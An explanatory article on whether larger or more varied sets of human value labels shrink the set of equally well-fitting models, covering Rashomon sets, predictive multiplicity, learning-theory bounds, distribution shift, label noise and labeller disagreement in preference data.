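# Does more data on human values narrow the set of models that fit it equally well?

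## What it means for models to fit value labels equally well

Developers mostly use examples to teach AI systems to respect human values. They collect value labels, which are human judgments used as training data, and adjust a model until its outputs match them. Many rules can account for the same labels, so a model that matches them may not have learned the rule the labellers had in mind. Two models that follow different rules can score the same on every ordinary test and still give opposite answers to a new kind of question. Whether larger or more varied sets of labels reduce the number of such models depends partly on the data and partly on how one counts the models.

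Suppose labellers mark it "wrong" to steal a colleague's wallet, hit a stranger in a queue or lie to a buyer about a car's brakes, and "not wrong" to lend a neighbour a ladder or eat an apple. At least three candidate concepts (rules that could account for the labels) fit all five: an act is wrong if it harms someone, if it breaks a norm, or if the labellers' community disapproves of it.

A pedestrian crosses an empty street against a red light in a town where nobody minds. The act breaks a norm but harms no one and draws no disapproval, so the norm rule labels it "wrong" while the harm and disapproval rules label it "not wrong". A case like this, on which candidate concepts give different labels, is called a separating case. One yes/no label can split three rules into at most two groups, so another case is needed to separate the harm rule from the disapproval rule. For example, a baker might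 open next door to a weaker rival and put him out of business in a town that regards this as fair competition. The rival suffers, but the baker has broken no norm and nobody disapproves, so only the harm rule labels the act "wrong".

### Verdicts, preferences and demonstrations

The labels in that example are verdicts on acts. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a well-known collection of such labels, the ETHICS dataset, with more than 130,000 examples. In its commonsense part, a model reads a first-person story and predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. Training moves the model's answers toward the human verdicts, and the test measures how often they match the verdicts on stories kept out of training. The labellers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues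 removed scenarios with low agreement and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. That makes sense for a test of basic moral knowledge, but it probably also removes many separating cases, quite possibly including the red-light story, because people who hold different rules will disagree on them.

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person finds better. The usual terms for the two answers, which *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for this kind of data, also uses, are "chosen" and "rejected". Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers and helps to train or steer another model. The basic test of a reward model is how often it scores the chosen answer higher in held-out pairs, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour as well. People make these choices under instructions,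 in a particular culture and often in a hurry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. "Prefer the answer that sounds sure" is therefore also a candidate concept, and it may fit the labels well.

A person can demonstrate the wanted behaviour, for instance by writing the reply an assistant should give to a request for dangerous advice. Training makes the model more likely to produce each word of that reply. Developers can then test the model by measuring the probability it assigns to demonstrations it has not seen, or by having people compare its replies with the human ones. Two models rarely produce identical text, so someone has to decide which differences count as disagreement. If one model refuses a request and the other complies, they obviously disagree.

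In all three settings, the training data and the ordinary held-out test come from the same training distribution, with the same kinds of cases at the same frequencies. Cases that are absent from this distribution or very rare in it are off-distribution.

### The Rashomon set and how to measure it

Breiman (2001) gave the problem its usual name, the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident in court. If an analyst wants the best linear equation using five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 combinations to choose from. Many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error, so the variables that seem to matter depend on which equation the analyst picks. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

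Models of different types can also fit the same data about equally well while relying on different variables. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several types on a dataset of loan applicants. Boosted decision trees reached 72.3% test accuracy and an additive risk model reached 73.8%, a gap well within the variation between test samples. The trees depended most on an external risk score, which the additive model hardly used. It depended most on the number of recent credit inquiries. The two models are analogous to a harm rule and a norm rule that fit the same value labels.

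To make "equally well" exact, one has to fix a model class *F*, a set of labelled cases and a tolerance θ. Write *L(f)* for the share of those cases that model *f* gets wrong, and *L(best)* for the lowest share that any model in *F* achieves. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set, for any such measure of error, as

*R(θ)* = { *f* in *F* : *L(f)* ≤ *L(best)* + θ }

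If the best model is right on 90% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set *R(θ)* contains every model in the class *F* that is right on at least 89%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of *R(θ)* divided by the size of *F*. For a finite class, both sizes can be counts of models. Neural networks have continuous weights, so there are infinitely many of them, and the ratio compares volumes instead. The volumes can count some models more heavily than others if necessary.

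Definitions of the set differ in how they limit a model's loss. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) includes every model whose loss stays below a fixed threshold, so labels that are harder to fit can leave the set empty. Other definitions compare each model's loss with that of the best available model, so the set always contains at least that model. Anyone who reports that new data "shrank the set" should say which definition they used.

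*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures of predictive multiplicity, the paper's term for conflicting predictions by models of nearly equal accuracy. The ratio does not record these conflicts. Both measures compare models in the Rashomon set with a baseline model, normally the one a developer would deploy. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one other model's prediction differs from the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model's predictions differ from the baseline's.

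Suppose that a model class contains three models with the following answers to ten cases (W for "wrong", N for "not wrong", errors in bold):

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human label | W | W | W | W | W | N | N | N | N | N | |
| Model A | **N** | W | W | W | W | N | N | N | N | N | 90% |
| Model B | W | W | W | **N** | W | N | N | N | N | N | 90% |
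| Model C | W | W | W | W | W | N | N | **W** | N | N | 90% |

All three are in the Rashomon set even at a tolerance of zero. With A as the baseline, at least one other model differs from it on cases 1, 4 and 8, so ambiguity is 30%. B and C each differ from A on two cases, so discrepancy is 20%.

When models output probabilities, ambiguity can count a tiny difference as a full conflict, as Hsu and Calmon point out. For example, if one model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51, they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

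### Equal accuracy, different answers

On yes/no cases, two models disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of cases, their disagreement is 20% minus twice the share of cases on which both are wrong. It can therefore range from 0%, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if their mistakes never coincide, as with A and B in the table. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of cases and they would disagree on 18%. Knowing that two models are each right on 90% of cases is therefore not enough to determine where in this range their disagreement falls.

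Marx and colleagues proved in general that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. More accurate models therefore have less room to conflict, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes better data will resolve their disagreements.

That limit doesn't apply to ambiguity, which counts every point on which any models in the set disagree. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 points in four equal groups and four linear classifiers, each wrong on a different group. Every classifier is 75% accurate, and any two disagree on half the points. But there is no point on which all four agree, so ambiguity is 100%.

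Real data fall between these extremes. Marx and colleagues searched for every linear model within 1% of the best one's accuracy at predicting rearrest among criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset. Discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity 44%. The best model was wrong on about a third of the cases, so discrepancy could have been as high as about 66%. Across eight datasets of this kind, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%, although the error rates were all between 31% and 38%.

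Neural networks show a similar spread. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random choices such as the starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, average accuracy was about 86% and ambiguity reached roughly 50%. Two networks at that accuracy can conflict on at most 28% of the pictures, so much of the 50% comes from pooling many networks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy was about 93% and ambiguity usually stayed below 20%.

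These limits apply only to the kinds of cases used to measure accuracy. On other kinds of cases, equally accurate models can disagree every time. For example, a model that follows the harm rule and one that follows the norm rule can both be perfect on thefts and assaults but disagree on every harmless breach of a rule. This can happen even when the data includes such breaches. If they make up 1% of the cases, a model that gets all of them wrong and everything else right is still 99% accurate.

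In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Held-out tests support claims only about average performance on future cases from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues backed this up with experiments on models that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

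### Three meanings of "the size of the set"

Shrinking the set of fitting models with more data could mean reducing any of three quantities. The first is the number of distinct prediction patterns among those models, where a pattern is a model's full set of answers to a given list of cases. The second is the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of the model class that fits. The third is how much the fitting models disagree on a given set of cases, which ambiguity and discrepancy measure.

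The number of models that fit and their share of the model class can move in different directions. For example, the most permissive model class contains every possible pattern of answers to a list of yes/no cases. If an error rate of up to 10% is allowed, 11 of the 1,024 patterns for ten cases fit (about 1.1%), made up of the perfect one and the ten with a single error. With twenty cases, two errors are allowed, and 211 of the 1,048,576 patterns fit (about 0.02%).

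| | 10 labelled cases | 20 labelled cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns that fit | 11 | 211 |
| Share of the class | 1.07% | 0.02% |
| Ambiguity on those cases | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the data made the set nineteen times larger by number of patterns but about fifty times smaller as a share of all possible patterns. Ambiguity didn't change, since for every case some qualifying pattern still gets it wrong. Real model classes are far less permissive, because a model's answer about one case of theft constrains its answer about the next. But the arithmetic shows that "the set shrank" is meaningless without a stated measure.

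The share can also change because the model class changed. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noisy labels lead analysts to choose simpler model classes, and they show on 19 datasets that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. As a class gets simpler, it loses bad models much faster than good ones, so the ratio can rise while the number of fitting models falls. They also found that the models in the set tend to differ more in their predictions as label noise increases, which is a reason for some caution about value labels. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, suggests that the effect may be weaker where the input determines the label, as a photograph of a chair does. Verdicts on theft are probably close to this case, but choices between two decent answers to the same question probably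 aren't, and more of those choices need not bring the models closer together.

The number of models that fit is a poor guide to how much they disagree. On tabular data, Apicella and colleagues got their larger Rashomon sets (sets of models that fit about equally well) by varying the order of the training examples, and those sets had low ambiguity, meaning that few examples received conflicting predictions. Varying the starting weights generally gave smaller sets whose models disagreed more. These sets contain only the models reached in 100 training runs, so they provide little evidence about all the models that would fit.

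A sample of models seems to approximate the whole set better when the sample is more varied. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small collection of models closely approximated a variant of ambiguity computed over roughly two million decision trees, and attributes this to variation in both the data and the model settings. Marx and colleagues used 1,100 classifiers that differed in only one kind of setting and measured an ambiguity of 10% on the COMPAS data, while the full search found 44%. A low ambiguity figure from near-identical training runs should therefore be treated as a lower bound.

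For someone who wants to know how a model will act in situations its training did not cover, what matters is how much the equally well-fitting models disagree, which can only be measured on a stated set of cases. *Data as a Lever* (2025) builds the Rashomon set on training data and measures ambiguity on a separate test set. That test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, though the definition doesn't require it to. The harm, norm and disapproval rules produce a single pattern of answers on the wallet, the queue, the brakes, the ladder and the apple, for an ambiguity of 0%, but three patterns on the red light and the rival bakery, for an ambiguity of 100%.

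## What more examples of the same kind rule out

Suppose the harm rule is right and labellers apply it without error. Real value labels contain errors, but the effect of quantity is easier to see without them. The norm rule fits the data until the sample includes a case where the two rules differ, such as the pedestrian who crosses an empty street on red, and one such label is enough to rule out the norm rule.

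How soon more examples rule out a wrong concept depends on how often it differs from the truth. If a candidate concept differs from the truth on a fraction *d* of the training distribution, a random example fails to reveal the difference with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* independent examples all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*.

| Share of cases on which the rule is wrong (*d*) | Examples for a 95% chance of eliminating it |
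| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

If a model disagrees with the labels on a fraction *d* of the training distribution, about 3/*d* examples are usually enough to rule it out. If *d* is zero, no number of examples will. For example, suppose the labels mark harmful acts as wrong, and the training distribution contains thefts, assaults and borrowed ladders but no harmless breach of a norm. A model that instead marks every breach of a norm as wrong will fit a billion of these labels as perfectly as it fits ten.

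In the table, one wrong answer disqualifies a rule, but developers are rarely so strict. With a tolerance of 1%, a rule that is wrong on 0.1% of cases stays in the Rashomon set however much data they collect, because its measured error settles near 0.1%. More data of the same kind eliminates only the rules whose error exceeds the tolerance. At a tolerance of zero, with perfect labels and a fixed model class, the set can only shrink as examples are added. Learning theorists call this set of surviving rules the version space.

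### Eliminating all the bad rules together

A developer doesn't know in advance which wrong rules to worry about, so a useful guarantee has to cover all of them. Take a finite model class *H* that contains the true rule, write |*H*| for the number of rules in it, and call a rule bad if its error on the training distribution is greater than ε. The argument has three steps:

1. A given bad rule fits all *n* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which is at most e^(−ε*n*).
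2. There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*n*).
3. Setting this equal to a small probability *q* and solving for ε gives ε = (ln|*H*| + ln(1/*q*)) / *n*.

So, with probability at least 1 − *q*, every rule that fits all *n* examples has an error of at most ε. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved this standard result in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). Two such rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2ε of cases.

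For a million rules, 10,000 examples and *q* = 0.05, the formula gives (13.8 + 3.0) / 10,000, or an error of about 0.17%. Any two survivors therefore disagree on at most 0.34% of cases from the training distribution. With 100,000 examples, they would disagree on at most 0.034%.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Eliminating one particular rule that is wrong on 0.1% of cases takes about 3,000 examples, while eliminating every rule at least that bad from a set of a million takes about 17,000.

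But the number of rules still matters, because with enough candidates, some will fit the data by luck. Schapire and Sinha (2019) describe a classroom demonstration of this in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes on machine learning theory. Each of 95 students wrote down 20 bits and compared them with 20 bits that Schapire had chosen by tossing a coin. The best student matched eight of the first ten but only six of the last ten. Any one guesser has about a 5% chance of matching at least eight bits out of ten, so about five students in a class of 95 should do so.

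This is a serious limitation for large neural networks. According to another set of lecture notes from Princeton University, the bound is useful as long as ln|*H*| does not grow faster than the training set. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000,000,000 settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. The bound on its error stays above 100% until the developer has more than 11 billion labels, while the ETHICS dataset has about 130,000.

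Developers can still measure a trained network's error on held-out cases. Those cases played no part in choosing the network, so the calculation for a single rule applies. If the network makes no mistakes on 10,000 held-out cases, its error is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to networks that developers have trained and tested, not to the many other settings that fit the training data.

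Counting rules also fails when a class contains infinitely many, as the class of all linear models does. Blumer and colleagues replaced the count with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "wrong if the damage exceeds some amount" have a VC dimension of 1, because some threshold gives either answer for a single case, but no threshold makes the smaller of two damages wrong and the larger one fine. Linear models with 30 inputs have a VC dimension of 31. By the formula they proved, about 257,000 examples are enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that every such model that fits them all has an error of at most 1%.

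That figure is a worst case and probably far too pessimistic for most data, but the rate of improvement is harder to beat. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) presents both the general upper bound and a lower bound that applies to every method of learning from examples. The lower bound says that, for some distribution and some true rule in the class, the error is at least proportional to the VC dimension divided by *n*. With ten times as many labels, a guarantee that covers all distributions can therefore improve by at most a factor of about ten.

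### The cases on which survivors still disagree

Even if any two models that fit the data rarely disagree, the data can still leave a lot of ambiguity. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes the worst case, in which many rules besides the true one fit the data, and each is wrong on a different small part of the distribution.

Suppose there are 1,000 such rivals, each wrong on its own thousandth of the cases. Any two of them disagree on only 0.2% of cases, but ambiguity starts at 100% because every case has one rival that gets it wrong. After 3,000 random labelled examples, about 50 rivals are left and ambiguity has fallen to about 5%. After 10,000, the chance that none is left is roughly 95%. In this example, more data of the same kind removes nearly all the ambiguity, even though any two rivals that survive still disagree on 0.2% of cases.

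The disagreement coefficient measures how far a given problem is from this worst case. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, defines it using all the models that differ from the true rule on at most a share *r* of cases. At least two of these models disagree on some share of cases, and the coefficient is the largest value, for any *r*, of that share divided by *r*. Once there is enough data to guarantee that every surviving model has an error of at most ε, the survivors' ambiguity is at most the coefficient times ε.

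Suppose that acts range evenly from harmless to disastrous on a scale from 0 to 1, and that an act is wrong if it lies above some cut-off. If a model is within *r* of the truth, its cut-off is within *r* of the true one, on either side. The contested zone is therefore 2*r* wide, so the coefficient is 2. With an error bound of 0.17%, ambiguity is at most 0.34%, the same as the limit for a single pair.

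The coefficient is larger when the label is rare. Suppose a reply is acceptable only if its tone falls in a narrow band between blunt and flattering, and that 1% of replies do. Hanneke's formula for such bands gives a coefficient of 1 divided by the band's width, or 100. A model that rejects every acceptable reply is wrong on only 1% of replies. If the permitted error is larger than that, the model can also accept a tiny band anywhere else on the scale, so every reply is contested. If the permitted error is below 1%, both ends of a model's band must lie close to the true ends, and the contested share of replies is at most four times the permitted error.

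Extra data can therefore have a sudden effect. With a million possible bands on a fine grid, 1,000 examples guarantee an error of at most 1.7%, but ambiguity can still be as high as 100%. Ten thousand examples guarantee an error of at most 0.17%, which limits ambiguity to at most 0.7%.

For linear models, the coefficient depends on the number of inputs. Hanneke puts it between about 0.8 and 3.1 times the square root of that number when the boundary passes through the centre of a sphere and cases are spread evenly over the surface. With 100 inputs, the coefficient is between about 8 and 31. No comparable figure is available for large language models, so it isn't clear how quickly their contested cases should disappear.

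Researchers introduced the coefficient to study active learning, in which the learner chooses which cases people label. In a simple version, the learner requests a label only when two surviving rules disagree on the case, because labels on other cases would eliminate no rules. According to *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026), a small coefficient suggests that this kind of strategy can narrow the version space efficiently. For the norm rule with *d* = 0.1%, one well-chosen label can replace 3,000 random ones. But if the pool of cases contains no harmless breach of a norm, the learner has no useful label to request.

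### Carrying the guarantee to new cases

All of these guarantees concern the training distribution. The simplest way to extend them to a new distribution is to limit how much more common any kind of case can be there. If no kind is more than *K* times as common in the new distribution as in training, two models that disagree on a share *s* of the training distribution disagree on at most *K* × *s* of the new one. *K* is the largest density ratio.

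Suppose harmless breaches of norms make up 1% of the training data and all of the cases after deployment, with the same mix of breaches in both. The largest density ratio is then 100, so the limit rises from 0.34% to 34%. Counting labels gives the same result. About 100 of the 10,000 training examples are harmless breaches, and applying the finite-class bound to 100 examples limits error to 17% and disagreement to 34%.

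The limit is this loose because it has to hold for every one of a million rules, including any that fit the examples by chance. The norm rule, which is wrong on every harmless breach, would fit all 10,000 examples with a probability of about 10^−44. A wrong rule that gets most breaches right is harder to rule out. Either a million examples from the original distribution or 10,000 labelled breaches would bring the limit back to 0.34%.

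If the new distribution includes cases that never occur in training, the largest density ratio is infinite and the calculation gives no limit. The models that still fit the data might agree on those cases or disagree on every one.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take a different approach that can work even then. For each pair of models in the class, they compare how often the two models disagree on the training distribution with how often they disagree on the new one. The largest gap over all pairs is half of what they call the HΔH-divergence. If two models disagree on 0.34% of the training distribution, their disagreement on the new distribution is at most 0.34% plus that gap.

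For instance, suppose every training case involves damage of an even number of dollars up to 1,000, and every new case an odd number. No new case occurred in training, so the density ratio is infinite. But if every model in the class calls an act wrong above some cut-off, its answers on the even amounts determine its answers on all but at most one of the odd amounts. Two models disagree only on the amounts between their cut-offs, and any such range contains almost equally many even and odd numbers. Their disagreement rates on training and new cases therefore differ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

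Without such a restriction, the gap can be very large. If the class contains both the harm rule and the norm rule, and the new cases are all harmless breaches, the two rules disagree on 1% of training cases and 100% of new ones. The gap is then at least 99 percentage points, which makes the limit useless.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that a model's error on the new distribution is at most the sum of three terms: its error in training, half the divergence, and the lowest combined error that any single model in the class achieves on the two distributions. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that the last term is zero if the same true rule governs both distributions and belongs to the class. So if the value labels are perfect and follow one such rule, only the first two terms matter.

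More labels reduce only the first of those two. The divergence depends on the model class and the two distributions, so another million examples of the same kind would not change it. Developers can estimate it without any labels by training a classifier to tell training cases from new ones, using a class of classifiers rich enough to represent any disagreement between two of the original models. If the best such classifier is wrong half the time on both kinds of case, the estimated divergence is zero. If it is wrong 40% of the time, the estimate is 20 percentage points, and if it is never wrong, the estimate is 100. Finding the best classifier is usually intractable, and using a poor one makes the estimate too low.

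### Why the number of near-perfect models can still grow

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict all this. They asked how much choice a lender or employer has among equally accurate models, some of which treat groups more fairly than others. For large *N*, the number of near-optimal models for *N* records grows roughly as *B*^*N*, where *B* is between 1 and 2 and rises with the tolerance. A dataset of 1,000 German credit records had about 5 × 10^65 such models at a tolerance of 0.5%, and about 6 × 10^119 at 2%. Doubling the number of records roughly squares these figures.

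Dai and colleagues count any assignment of yes or no to the *N* records as a model, which makes 2^*N* models in all. They don't restrict the model class, and they note that ordinary training might never find some of these models. *N* is the number of records on which they compare models, so each new record adds one more yes or no to every model. Because the class is unrestricted, a model's assignments on the first 1,000 records don't constrain its assignment on the next.

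As more cases are added, the number of patterns that qualify grows, but their share of all possible patterns falls because *B* is less than 2. The toy example with ten and twenty cases showed the same thing. At a tolerance of 2%, the 6 × 10^119 models that qualify for the German records are about one in 10^181 of all possible models.

The number of patterns grows much more slowly in a restricted class. Blumer and colleagues proved that if a class has a finite VC dimension, the number of patterns it can produce grows only as a power of *N*. Linear models with 30 inputs can produce at most about 10^60 patterns on 1,000 records, including both good and bad ones. That is fewer than the number of near-optimal models in Dai and colleagues' count at the smaller tolerance. Doubling the number of records multiplies this limit by about two billion, which is far less than squaring it would.

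The theorem also depends on allowing some error. At a tolerance of zero, only one pattern qualifies, however many records there are. With perfect labels and up to 20 errors in 1,000, about 3.5 × 10^41 patterns qualify. The German figure at the same tolerance is much larger because many of the outcomes are uncertain, and changing the prediction for an applicant with a near-even chance of repaying lowers expected accuracy by almost nothing. For the same reason, a random near-optimal model at a tolerance of 2% differed from the best model on 12% of predictions in the German data, compared with 7% in Adult, another standard dataset, and 5% in a set of health records. If every outcome were certain, no model within that tolerance could differ on more than 2%.

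The theorem is about how many ways there are to be slightly wrong on a longer list of questions, so it doesn't show that more data is less informative. Dai and colleagues also provide some evidence that models from a restricted class stay closer to the best one. Random near-optimal patterns used almost the whole tolerance, while the linear models they trained with varying settings used on average about 40% of it on the German data, 15% on Adult and 2% on the health records. These averages cover only the models their sampling produced, but those models are closer to what a developer would deploy.

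In *Reimagining Meaningful Model Multiplicity*, Globus-Harris and Garg define multiplicity within a chosen model class, relative to the lowest-error model in that class. This definition seems more useful for value labels than counting models without restriction.

### Redrawing the training data

A developer who collected a new training set of the same size from the same source would usually get a different model. If the labels are perfect, the finite-class bound limits how often the two models disagree. For example, if two teams each draw 10,000 examples and choose a rule that fits them from the same million candidates, there is at least a 90% chance that their rules disagree on at most 0.34% of cases. Four times as many examples would cut that limit to a quarter.

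Variation of this kind falls more slowly when the labels are partly random. George, Needell and Ustun (*Observational Multiplicity*, 2025) studied models that predict probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower misses a payment. The data show only whether each borrower missed a payment, and the same borrowers could easily have had different outcomes. George and colleagues keep the cases fixed, redraw the labels and retrain the model. They call the variance of a case's predicted probability across these redraws its regret. If there were no randomness in the labels, every redraw would give the same labels and regret would be zero.

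For logistic regression on reasonably well-behaved data, regret provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. Regret is a variance, so the typical change in a prediction shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*, and four times as many examples cut it by about half.

The relevant *n* can be much smaller than the size of the dataset. In an example with two groups that share no features, each group's regret depends only on its own size, so adding people to the large group does not reduce the regret of the small one. If the true probability is 50%, predictions typically change by half a percentage point for a group of 10,000 when the data are redrawn, and by five points for a group of 100.

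George and colleagues tested the formula on three datasets about breast cancer, bank marketing and sleep apnoea. They kept the real features but generated the labels from a known model so that they could redraw the labels. The predicted regret was close to the observed regret for the great majority of cases. Most of the exceptions were in the bank data, where 110 of about 41,000 cases belonged to three categories that behaved differently. The tests compared cases within datasets of fixed size, so only the proof supports the 1/*n* rate.

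Another experiment started with half of each training set and added labels from the other half. On the breast cancer and bank data, choosing the cases with the highest regret worked better than choosing at random, but it made little difference on the apnoea data. On the breast cancer data, adding three well-chosen labels worked as well as adding the whole second half.

They also estimated regret for about 13 million American home loans, using boosted decision trees trained on three quarters of them. These labels were real, so the researchers had to redraw them from the model's own predicted probabilities. For 98% of the loans, regret was below 0.0001, so the predicted probability would typically move by less than one percentage point. The highest regret was 0.022, or about 15 points. Loans to borrowers who had missed a payment were more likely to have high regret.

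## What unlimited labels would still leave open

The guarantees for perfect labels keep improving as the data grows. Real labellers misread stories and press the wrong button, and these mistakes can prevent some wrong rules from being ruled out, however much data is collected.

Suppose a rival rule differs from the true one on a fraction *d* of cases, and random mistakes flip a share *r* of the labels. With enough data, the true rule's measured error settles at *r*, since it conflicts only with the flipped labels. The rival has the same error on the cases where the two rules agree. Where they differ, it conflicts with every correct label, which is a share of 1 − *r*. Its total error is therefore

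(1 − *d*) × *r* + *d* × (1 − *r*) = *r* + *d*(1 − 2*r*)

and its extra error, compared with the true rule, is *d*(1 − 2*r*). If 20% of labels are wrong, a rival that differs on 1% of cases looks only 0.6 percentage points worse. At a tolerance of 1%, every rival with *d* up to 1.67% stays in the Rashomon set, however large the dataset.

| Share of labels flipped (*r*) | Extra error of the rival | Largest *d* within a tolerance of 1% |
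| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | *d* | 1.00% |
| 8% | 0.84 × *d* | 1.19% |
| 20% | 0.60 × *d* | 1.67% |
| 38.5% | 0.23 × *d* | 4.35% |
| 50% | 0 | no limit |

The rates of 8% and 38.5% are the ends of the range that Semenova and colleagues cite for real datasets.

A developer who keeps only the best-fitting rule can still find the true one, because the true rule has the lowest error at any *r* below 50%. Wrong labels only increase the number of examples needed. If a rival differs from the true rule on 0.1% of cases and a fifth of the labels are wrong, the developer needs roughly 9,000 examples for a 95% chance that the true rule fits better, compared with 3,000 when the labels are perfect.

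All this assumes that mistakes fall evenly. Suppose the harm rule is right, but labellers mark 60% of harmless norm breaches "wrong" out of habit. The norm rule then fits better, because it matches 60% of the labels on those cases and the harm rule matches only 40%. More labels of this kind would only make it more certain that the norm rule fits better.

### Does noise enlarge the set or shrink it?

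Semenova and colleagues connect noise to larger Rashomon ratios in four steps:

1. Random label flips increase the variance of a model's errors.
2. Higher variance widens the likely gap between a model's error in training and its error on new cases.
3. An analyst who notices the gap switches to a simpler model class. On four datasets, cross-validation favoured shallower decision trees as the researchers flipped more labels.
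4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, as the 19 datasets showed for trees of depth one to seven and linear models with one to four variables.

This route probably matters most when data is scarce. The variance term in their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so an analyst with unlimited labels would see no gap and have no reason to simplify.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to large datasets. They flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and kept the model class fixed at sparse trees of depth four. On average, more trees fell within the tolerance as the noise increased. The formula above predicts this, because flipping labels multiplies every rival's extra error by 1 − 2*r*, which brings more rivals within a fixed distance of the best model.

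Semenova and colleagues also prove that noise raises the ratio of well-fitting models to allowed models in ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. The noise acts like a stronger penalty, which shrinks the class of allowed models faster than the set that fits. But the proof adds noise only to the inputs, not to the labels. In data on human values, that would correspond to a garbled story rather than a wrong verdict. They acknowledge that the evidence for label noise is mostly experimental.

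*Data as a Lever* reports the opposite trend, with less multiplicity where the classes overlap more, that is, where similar cases more often carry different labels. The results don't conflict, because Semenova and colleagues measure each model against the best one, while *Data as a Lever* applies one fixed maximum loss to every version of the dataset. Four rules are enough to show how much this matters:

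| | Error with clean labels | Error with 20% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rule | 0% | 20.0% |
| Rival with *d* = 2% | 2% | 21.2% |
| Rival with *d* = 8% | 8% | 24.8% |
| Rival with *d* = 15% | 15% | 29.0% |
| Rules within 5 points of the best | 2 | 3 |
| Rules with an error of at most 22% | 4 | 2 |

Noise makes the set larger by one definition and smaller by the other. The rules rank in the same order in both columns, so the smaller set under the fixed limit doesn't mean we know more about which rule is right. A developer with clean labels could get the same reduction by lowering the limit. If the limit were 15%, the noisy labels would exclude even the true rule.

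*Data as a Lever* also makes a different comparison, between neighbouring datasets. These are versions of one dataset that differ in a few examples, such as two copies with missing values filled in differently. Its theorem covers datasets that differ in a single example. If one version of that example is harder for all the good models and for the best possible ones, then the dataset containing it has more overlap and its Rashomon set lies inside the other's. The extension to many examples is a conjecture. In experiments on census income data, where algorithms chose which examples to label next, the average rank correlation between overlap and ambiguity was negative in every setting, but ranged from −0.01 for some random forests to −0.85 for some small neural networks.

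The relative definition seems more useful for judging whether more value labels help. A developer with noisy labels still has to choose among the best models available, and the fixed limit mainly measures how hard the labels are to predict.

### Labellers who disagree for reasons

Most conflicts between labels in preference data have causes other than random mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair diverging if the labellers disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

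They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear request, with two valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
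| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The samples were small, so minor differences between these shares mean little. But Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the disagreements at least partly to things like style or different readings of the request. Carelessness doesn't fully explain even the disagreements in the last row, since people can notice the same error and differ on how much it matters.

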